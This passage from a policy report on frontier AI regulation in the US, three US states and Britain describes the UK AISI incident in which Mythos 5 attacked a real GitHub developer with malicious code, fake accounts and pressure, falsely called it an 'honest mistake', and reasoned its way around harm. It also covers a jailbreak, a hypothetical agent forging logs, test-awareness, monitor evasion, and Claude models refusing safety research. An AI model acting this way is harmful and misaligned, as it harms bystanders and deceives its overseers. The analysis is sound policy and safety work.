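Other parts of the government could make the promises matter more. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The law firm expects the FTC to compel executives to testify. The FTC could also use its power over deceptive claims against a company that falsely said an auditor was checking its models.

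The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials considering how existing liability law applies to AI. Trump announced the group on 4 October. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report should come out around the start of February 2027.

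### Export controls on chips and models

Export controls are the only binding rules the federal government has aimed at frontier AI. The Commerce Department can require companies to get a licence before they export sensitive products, and breaking the rules is a crime. For several years it has used this power mainly to keep advanced AI chips out of China.

Chinese developers got around the restrictions by renting chips in data centres in other countries instead of importing them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule may slow China's frontier developers, but it doesn't require American developers to test their models.

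In June the department applied the same body of law to two American models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. Amazon had told officials that one of its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, which might let attackers use the model's hacking capabilities. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic said it couldn't separate out foreign users at short notice, and disabled both models for everyone.

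Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic called the jailbreaks "simple" and said that other public models had similar weaknesses (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerability and said it had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because neither the company nor the department explained what Anthropic changed to get the controls lifted.

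On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks itself and to report malicious activity. It had also agreed to work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable, and future models", as Lutnick wrote in a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The government therefore kept a role in Anthropic's releases, a few weeks after an order that had made such a role voluntary.

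The legal basis was shaky. The letter relied on a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and on another to stop products from reaching foreign military intelligence services. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies several problems:

- The department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.
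- It had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. A bill now before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have that power.
- The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreign person in the world.

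*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) attributes the difficulty to how companies sell AI. Export law was written for things that cross a border, but the model's weights stay on servers in the United States while people everywhere use it over the internet. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter. Lutnick withdrew the controls after 18 days, so the court may never have to decide whether they were lawful.

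The department could improve this without a new law. Mondaq suggests that it publish a control with technical criteria, so that every developer would know which abilities worry the government. That would also make it harder to single out one company.

### Is "voluntary" review really voluntary?

Critics on the left and right say that the government now in effect licenses frontier models. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, made the argument in June. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the progressive Center for American Progress, later made it at greater length. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the approach a "shadow AI policy" in which the government intervenes in individual companies without clear rules.

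Their best evidence is OpenAI's behaviour after the Anthropic letter. OpenAI had planned to release its new model GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after the letter. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news", and the company said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a full launch. Lutnick also described the talks with Anthropic as work to "analyze and approve" Fable, the kind of language a regulator would use about a licence.

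The Center for American Progress goes too far when it describes the government as punishing companies for not complying with its requests. Anthropic hadn't refused to take part in the framework, which was created seven weeks later. The letter was a response to a specific report of a security flaw, and the Center for American Progress acknowledges that action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The official's complaint about "recklessness" suggests that Anthropic's response to the government counted against it. But two cases in one month, before the framework existed, are weak evidence of how it has worked since. Companies were also giving CAISI their models long before anyone threatened them, so fear can't be the only reason they cooperate.

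The text of the order does not require developers to submit to the review, and the courts would probably agree. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, also calls the order voluntary in form, though its title refers to the order's "mandatory implications". But a court victory would come too late for a large developer. Anthropic lost access to its whole market as soon as it complied with the letter, and it regained access by negotiating. After seeing this, a rival would refuse a 30-day review only if it were very confident or cared very little about the government's goodwill.

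So the review is close to mandatory for the few companies whose models are strong enough at hacking to worry the NSA. In some ways it is worse than a licence, because a licensing law would normally set a standard for companies to meet, give officials a deadline and let rejected applicants appeal. The Foundation for American Innovation argued that in June even the administration didn't seem to know what it wanted from a model as capable as Mythos. The public gains little from this pressure on companies because it doesn't see the results of the review.

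The secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which the government accepts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejects the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but it notes that the Defense Department has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over an attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". A company in Anthropic's position therefore has some reason to worry about how officials use their discretion.

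The government has not used export controls or similar measures to make companies carry out the accord's four layers. A signatory that missed the December deadlines would mainly risk embarrassment.

### What Congress has before it

Congress could replace this mixture of pressure and promises with a law. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, provided that the government must disclose the decision and a court can review it. Altman said in September that he had expected Congress to set basic rules after he testified in 2023, but that it still hadn't, partly because the technology was changing so fast. Members have introduced several bills, including the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

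The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go furthest. It uses "superintelligence" in the usual sense, not the White House's. The bill would ban superintelligence and any AI with traits it lists as precursors. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for AI. The libertarian magazine Reason argues that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse.

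## What do the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require?

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but three states have. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final, amended version in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though some of its main duties begin a year later.

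The three laws share most of their text. Their definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a reportable incident match almost word for word in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A developer therefore faces roughly the same rules in all three states, with different deadlines and a few additions in New York and Illinois.

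### Which developers the laws cover

New York and Illinois use the same compute and revenue thresholds as California. A company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had combined revenue above the revenue threshold in the previous calendar year.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
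|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Incident report | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
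| Office in charge | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Who can sue for the main fines | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

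Smaller frontier developers have some duties too. They must publish basic information about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. But the fines in the table apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that hides an incident would not face them.

The revenue threshold leaves another gap, because a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells very little doesn't have to write a safety framework, even if its model is as capable as OpenAI's. California's legislators accepted this for now, but wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need another law.

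### What a large developer must publish

The safety framework covers "catastrophic risk", which the laws define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

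The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, reduces the risk, and takes the results into account before releasing the model or using it widely inside the company. It must also cover outside evaluators, protection of the model's weights, incident response and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

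California and New York require nearly identical frameworks, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls them identical. But California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires a description "in detail" of how it "handles" each one. A company could arguably satisfy California by explaining that it seldom uses outside evaluators. New York's wording makes a vague answer harder to defend, though it doesn't require outside evaluation either.

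A company must follow its published framework, but can weaken it later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The laws therefore let a company drop a promise, but make it harder to do so quietly.

A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. The model cards that companies already publish can serve as the report. Companies may redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger security, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years.

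In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while government bodies verify their claims. The law relies more on trust than on verification, because it gives officials no power to test a model or order an audit. The state depends on what companies send it, what employees disclose and what the Attorney General can find out using the office's ordinary powers. Ziosi also says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

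### What Illinois adds with its audits

Illinois sets conditions to keep auditors independent of the developers that hire them. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on its findings. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

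The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the requirements, where it has departed from them, and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The White House Accord does not require companies to publish either document.

The audit only has to cover compliance with the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and related disclosures. Incident reporting is in a separate section, so the audit doesn't have to cover it. The audit is useful for catching a company that doesn't follow its own framework, but it doesn't test whether the framework is good enough.

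New York may get closer to judging the substance of companies' frameworks. The state has launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review the frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. DIGIT can also make rules, including new reporting or publication requirements, so New York could require more information without passing another law. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general rule-making power under SB 53.

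### Confidential reports and whistleblowers

Much of the information the laws require goes only to officials. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. California receives these summaries through a portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, that also accepts incident reports from developers and the public. If someone else's model broke into a company's systems, the company could therefore report the break-in itself.

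All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. The public will instead get annual reports with anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. States have a decent case for keeping the details of a security flaw secret, but if only a few incidents occur, outsiders may learn very little from an anonymised summary.

Whistleblowers give officials a source of information that the company doesn't control. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers to retaliate against employees responsible for addressing catastrophic-incident risks who tell the authorities about a substantial danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell an employee who uses it each month what the company has done about the complaint. Davis Wright Tremaine lists enhanced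 internal reporting among the distinctive features of the Illinois law, but California's SB 53 already requires the same channel.

California makes it easier for these employees to win in court. Once an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the company's action against them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. General whistleblower laws in California and Illinois give other employees some protection. SB 53 leaves California's existing protections in place for them, and Illinois amended its whistleblower law to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the AI act in good faith. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so staff in New York must rely on other laws.

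### An example: a test agent breaks into another company

Suppose a developer had $800 million in revenue in 2026 and has trained a model above the compute threshold. On 1 March 2027 it learns that an agent running on that model left a hacking test and entered another company's systems. Nobody was hurt, and the damage came to a few hundred thousand dollars.

The developer counts as large in all three states. Being unreleased would not by itself exempt the model, because the laws define a frontier model by how much compute went into it. This definition avoids much of the EU's difficulty with models still in testing. But New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so it might not cover a model the company built and tested entirely elsewhere.

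A "critical safety incident" in all three states means one of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour

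On these facts, the developer probably doesn't have to report anything. Nobody touched the model's weights, and losing control of the model isn't enough because nobody was injured. The break-in may be the sort of unsupervised cyberattack that the definition of catastrophic risk mentions, but the damage was far below $1 billion.

Deception is the only ground for reporting that might apply. An agent that exploits a software flaw to reach the internet has got around a control, but it hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. The case for reporting would be much stronger if the agent also forged its activity logs to hide this from staff. Even if this happened during a hacking test, the exception for tests covers only those designed to bring out deception of the developer. The state would still have to show that the episode demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the laws don't define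 "materially".

If the developer knew about the forged logs on 1 March and the incident qualified, its report would be due by 4 March in New York and Illinois and by 16 March in California. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours in all three states.

The reporting deadline depends on when the developer discovers the deception. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. If it knew only about the break-in on 1 March and found the forged logs on 10 March, the reports would be due on 13 March. California counts from when the developer discovers the incident, so by the same reasoning the developer would have until 25 March.

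California said that OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto his broader bill, SB 1047, and then sign this narrower one. OpenAI has asked California to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

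This looks like a defect in the definition. Reports of near misses are often the most useful to a regulator, because there is still time to prevent something worse, but the laws mostly require a report only after people have been hurt or the damage is enormous. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, treats a serious cybersecurity breach as a reportable incident in its own right.

The state might still learn of the break-in in other ways. A safety employee who reasonably believed that it revealed a substantial danger could report it to the authorities in California or Illinois with legal protection, because that protection covers dangers that have not yet caused a disaster. The developer's next summary of internal-use risks might also mention it. And if the developer had promised in its framework to isolate hacking tests from the internet, the Attorney General could sue over the broken promise,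 even though the break-in itself was not reportable.

In September 2026 Wiener joined Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the New York and Illinois laws, in asking AI companies to negotiate a safety pact with independent verification. They said the pact should not replace legislation, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

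### How large the fines are

If the incident was reportable and the developer did not report it, California could fine it up to $1 million, or 0.125% of its $800 million revenue. New York and Illinois could each fine it up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million, or 0.375% of revenue, for a later one. The EU's limit of 3% of revenue would allow a fine of about $24 million.

An attorney general might be able to claim several violations, such as a misleading statement and a breach of the framework in addition to the missed report. The acts don't specify how to count violations. Even so, it would take 24 violations at $1 million each to match the EU's maximum, and the gap widens as a company grows. A large developer would probably worry more about bad publicity from a lawsuit than about the fine.

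New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The unit may matter as much as the size of the fines, because a fine is unlikely to deter developers if the state has no staff to pursue it.

### What the laws leave out

None of the three states requires a licence or government approval before a company releases a model. New York and Illinois do bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. In New York, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the company files this statement, renews it every two years and pays its share of the office's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but not whether the model is safe. Operating without a current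 statement can cost a company $1,000 a day in either state.

The laws also set no maximum level of risk. A company must explain how it decides whether to release a model, but it makes that decision itself and doesn't have to let the government test the model first. Unlike the European Commission, state officials get no power from these laws to delay, restrict or recall a model. Members of the public can't use the laws to sue a company over a safety failure, although California lets an employee sue over retaliation.

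Each law allows a state office to accept compliance with a future federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include comparable audits. The federal review is voluntary and its framework is unpublished, so the states have little to judge against these conditions.

### Why Colorado's AI Act is different

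Colorado's AI Act, which people often list alongside these laws, deals with a different problem. The original version, passed in 2024 and later rewritten, mainly aimed to prevent discrimination when AI helps decide things such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. It placed duties on both the companies that build such systems and the businesses that use them.

MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, makes the same distinction, noting that SB 53 regulates the developers of models and not the businesses that use AI tools with their customers. A law like Colorado's is meant for cases such as a bank using a program to reject loan applicants, however little compute went into the program. The frontier laws would not cover that program, but they would cover a powerful model that could help someone attack a power grid, whether or not anyone used it to assess loans. Colorado's original act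 has more in common with the EU's rules for high-risk systems than with the EU's duties for frontier developers.

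## What have Britain and the international summits contributed?

The American state laws put duties on developers but give officials no power to test models. Britain's Parliament has passed no frontier AI law, but the government runs an institute that tests models, the British counterpart of CAISI. Britain also started the series of international AI summits, at Bletchley Park in 2023.

### How the AI Security Institute works

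The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit. It renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, when ministers wanted more emphasis on national security and crime. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory powers of its own. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of around £66 million a year. The EU's AI Office has far greater legal powers but a much smaller evaluation unit. Britain's latest Budget added £500 million, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, but that sum also has to pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

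IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have voluntary agreements giving AISI early access to test their models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in August 2026 that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies.

But the US government can cut off AISI's access to models even when the developer is willing to cooperate. In October Narayan announced that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Trump administration had previously blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using such models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

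Much of AISI's work measures dangerous abilities, such as how well a model can hack or help someone make a biological weapon. AISI also studies alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as its developers and users intend. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues had four models work as coding assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The researchers found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but two Claude models, one of them unreleased at the time, often refused to help with the research.

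AISI publishes technical reports, a survey of trends across models, and free testing software. It doesn't pass or fail models, but ministers read its findings, and in late November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister about the growing risks. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, AISI found that the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 was doubling in under five months.

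### The July 2026 test of Mythos 5

AISI's most revealing test so far went badly wrong. In July 2026 it ran seven models through two cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for hacking exercises. Each model worked as an agent, choosing its own steps, and had to retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 122 runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. They hadn't specifically told the agents not to deceive people.

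On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour. The records showed 19 actions against real people and organisations across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried to solve the exercise by permitted means and failed. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it then inferred that the target network took software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It chose a project there belonging to a real developer with no connection to the test, got around GitHub's sign-up checks, and submitted malicious code to the project. It also used fake accounts and emails to press the developer to accept the code. This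 was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target by tampering with software the target relies on.

A member of the public examined the code and warned that it was malicious. Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried again to add the code, which the developer never accepted. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

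Part of the cause was a mistake in AISI's instructions, which in some runs made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules. A near-impossible task may push a model towards breaking the rules. But agents also targeted outsiders in some runs with correct instructions.

### What the replays showed

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether this was a reasonable mistake. They replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, using a simulator with no internet access.

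An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary, because the full record grows too long for it to process. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary that stated or suggested that the developer was a real person outside the test. In some replays they let the model carry on with its task. In others they asked it directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the exercise allowed it.

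After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered these questions correctly. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every replay the researchers observed, even with all 16 edits. They then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, which reduced attacks to 3 of 25 replays.

In the experiment, Mythos 5 gave its correct answers when researchers questioned it separately, and it often didn't consider harm at all while attacking. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm. These results don't quite support some press reports that the model knew it was hurting someone and didn't stop. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, writes that it continued "despite recognising that its actions could harm a real person".

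When Mythos 5 argued that the developer was simulated, its arguments were often poor. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the project's owner was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training that rewards finishing tasks caused it, but they acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect.

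Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. In its replays from one point in the record, Kumari reports, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. AISI also ran eight models through 100 similar simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. No other model did so in more than 8%, and the rates for Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, were 0.3% and 0%.

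XenoSpectrum points out that the two organisations explain that improvement differently. Anthropic thinks better training may have helped. AISI says the newer models may have behaved well because they suspected they were being tested for alignment. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so far more often. The results therefore can't show whether the newer models have become safer or only better at recognising a test.

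### Safe tests and realistic tests

AISI's openness about the incident is a point in favor of public testing. It disclosed the incident within a week, including its own mistakes, and later published its methods and figures. NIST's May announcement about CAISI's evaluations, by contrast, included no findings. AISI also worked from the models' full written reasoning, and it is giving the records to METR, an independent evaluation group, for a separate review.

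But the test itself put outsiders at risk. AISI had allowed open internet access when models were weaker and didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as they improved. It discovered the problem only afterwards, through its general security monitoring, because it wasn't monitoring the agents live. It has since stopped giving agents open internet access by default and is introducing live monitoring.

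These changes may make the results harder to interpret. Testers who cut off internet access have to simulate it, and strong models detect the simulation. In 89% of simulated runs, GPT-6 Astra's output described the responses it received as fabricated, so AISI can't be confident that the model would act the same way on a real network. Any regulator that relies on testing will face the same choice between realism and safety.

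AISI's findings also didn't oblige anyone to act. Selected organisations were already using Mythos 5, and AISI could neither restrict it nor order Anthropic to retrain it. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its general-release models would have flagged the behaviour. But Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's own monitors would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did in a similar incident at the company, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

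### The bill Britain has promised since 2024

The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto, which Hansen quotes in *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*, pledged binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Labour won the election and repeated the promise that July in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws.

The British government originally planned a narrow bill requiring companies to submit their models to AISI for testing. In June 2025, Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare* reported that ministers had postponed it to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, planned a comprehensive bill for the next session of Parliament instead, but that didn't appear either. In the spring of 2026, Computer Weekly's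 *The upcoming King’s Speech* complained that 20 months had passed without a bill or a consultation.

The summer's break-ins revived the subject under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham. In October Narayan promised to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with serious AI incidents and near misses. The bill mainly concerns essential services such as health, energy and water. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, said the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She warned that the duty to report incidents might apply only to the operators of essential services that AI had attacked.

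Part of that criticism may now be out of date. Later in October, Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government had tabled a clause for the same bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. If Parliament passes the clause in that form, British officials will no longer depend entirely on companies' goodwill. But inspection powers would still fall some way short of the frontier law Labour promised, which was to put requirements on the developers themselves.

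In September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a backbench bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, that would go much further. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), it would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could seriously damage British security by neutralising or evading human authorities. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gives the bill little chance, because such bills rarely become law and this one has no government backing.

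As of early December 2026, the British government had not introduced a frontier AI bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that ministers want common international safeguards first and will seek them through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. There is a reasonable case for this, since most frontier developers are abroad and a British law couldn't stop the US government from blocking AISI's access again. But a narrow bill could at least have stopped companies from withdrawing their cooperation, and the EU and three American states legislated without waiting for a global agreement.

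### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments have already held four summits in this series. None produced a treaty, and nobody faces a legal penalty for ignoring what they signed.

| Summit | What governments signed | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU |
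| Seoul, May 2024 | A leaders' declaration on safety, innovation and inclusion, and a ministers' statement on severe risks | 10 countries and the EU for the declaration; 27 countries and the EU for the statement |
| Paris, February 2025 | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China and India but not the United States or Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A declaration on spreading the benefits of AI | 92 countries and international organisations |

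The Bletchley summit's main achievement was getting the United States and China to endorse the same statement about catastrophic risk. The statement committed them to little beyond more research and talks. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, in which scientists led by Yoshua Bengio review the evidence for governments.

The most consequential document of the four summits came from companies. At Seoul, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and others joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, as well as Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu AI from China. Each company promised to:

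- assess the severe risks of its frontier models, including before release
- set thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable
- refrain from developing or releasing a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds
- publish a safety framework explaining all this before the Paris summit

The promise to hold back a dangerous model is, on paper, stronger than anything in the EU's AI Act or the American state laws. But each company chooses its own thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them, and can change them later. Companies have kept these commitments unevenly. The frameworks still mattered because California's legislators and the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice could build on them.

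Ministers at Seoul also agreed to work towards shared thresholds for severe risks in time for Paris, but the Paris statement contained none. By then President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed Western governments with a strong, cheap model. France called its meeting the "AI Action Summit" rather than the "AI Safety Summit", the name Britain had used. President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and the EU launched a plan to raise €200 billion.

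The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's statement, but Britain gave different reasons, saying it wanted more practical detail on global governance and more attention to national security. A few days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

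India's AI Impact Summit a year later kept the emphasis on growth and access. The United States and Britain endorsed the declaration this time. The Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani each announced plans to spend $100 billion or more, largely on data centres and the energy to run them. AI companies also signed new voluntary commitments, but these covered data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. More governments have signed as the texts have moved away from severe risks, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of progress on safety.

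### The testing network, the UN panel and the next attempt

The Seoul summit also led to a network of government testing institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with nine countries and the EU as members. The institutes have tested models together to compare methods, which could help developers avoid incompatible tests from different governments. The network has no power over companies or its own members. In December 2025 it too replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

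The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The panel's mandate is to summarise evidence in an annual report without prescribing policy. At the Dublin summit in October 2026, the news for frontier developers was that Virkkunen confirmed the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

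Burnham now wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. 10 Downing Street lists four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. Developers promised some of this at Seoul. Independent checking would be the most valuable addition if governments made it compulsory, but the published aims don't go that far. AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. He most needs to persuade the American government, which controls whether AISI can test most of the relevant models.

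## How do China, South Korea, Japan and Australia govern frontier AI?

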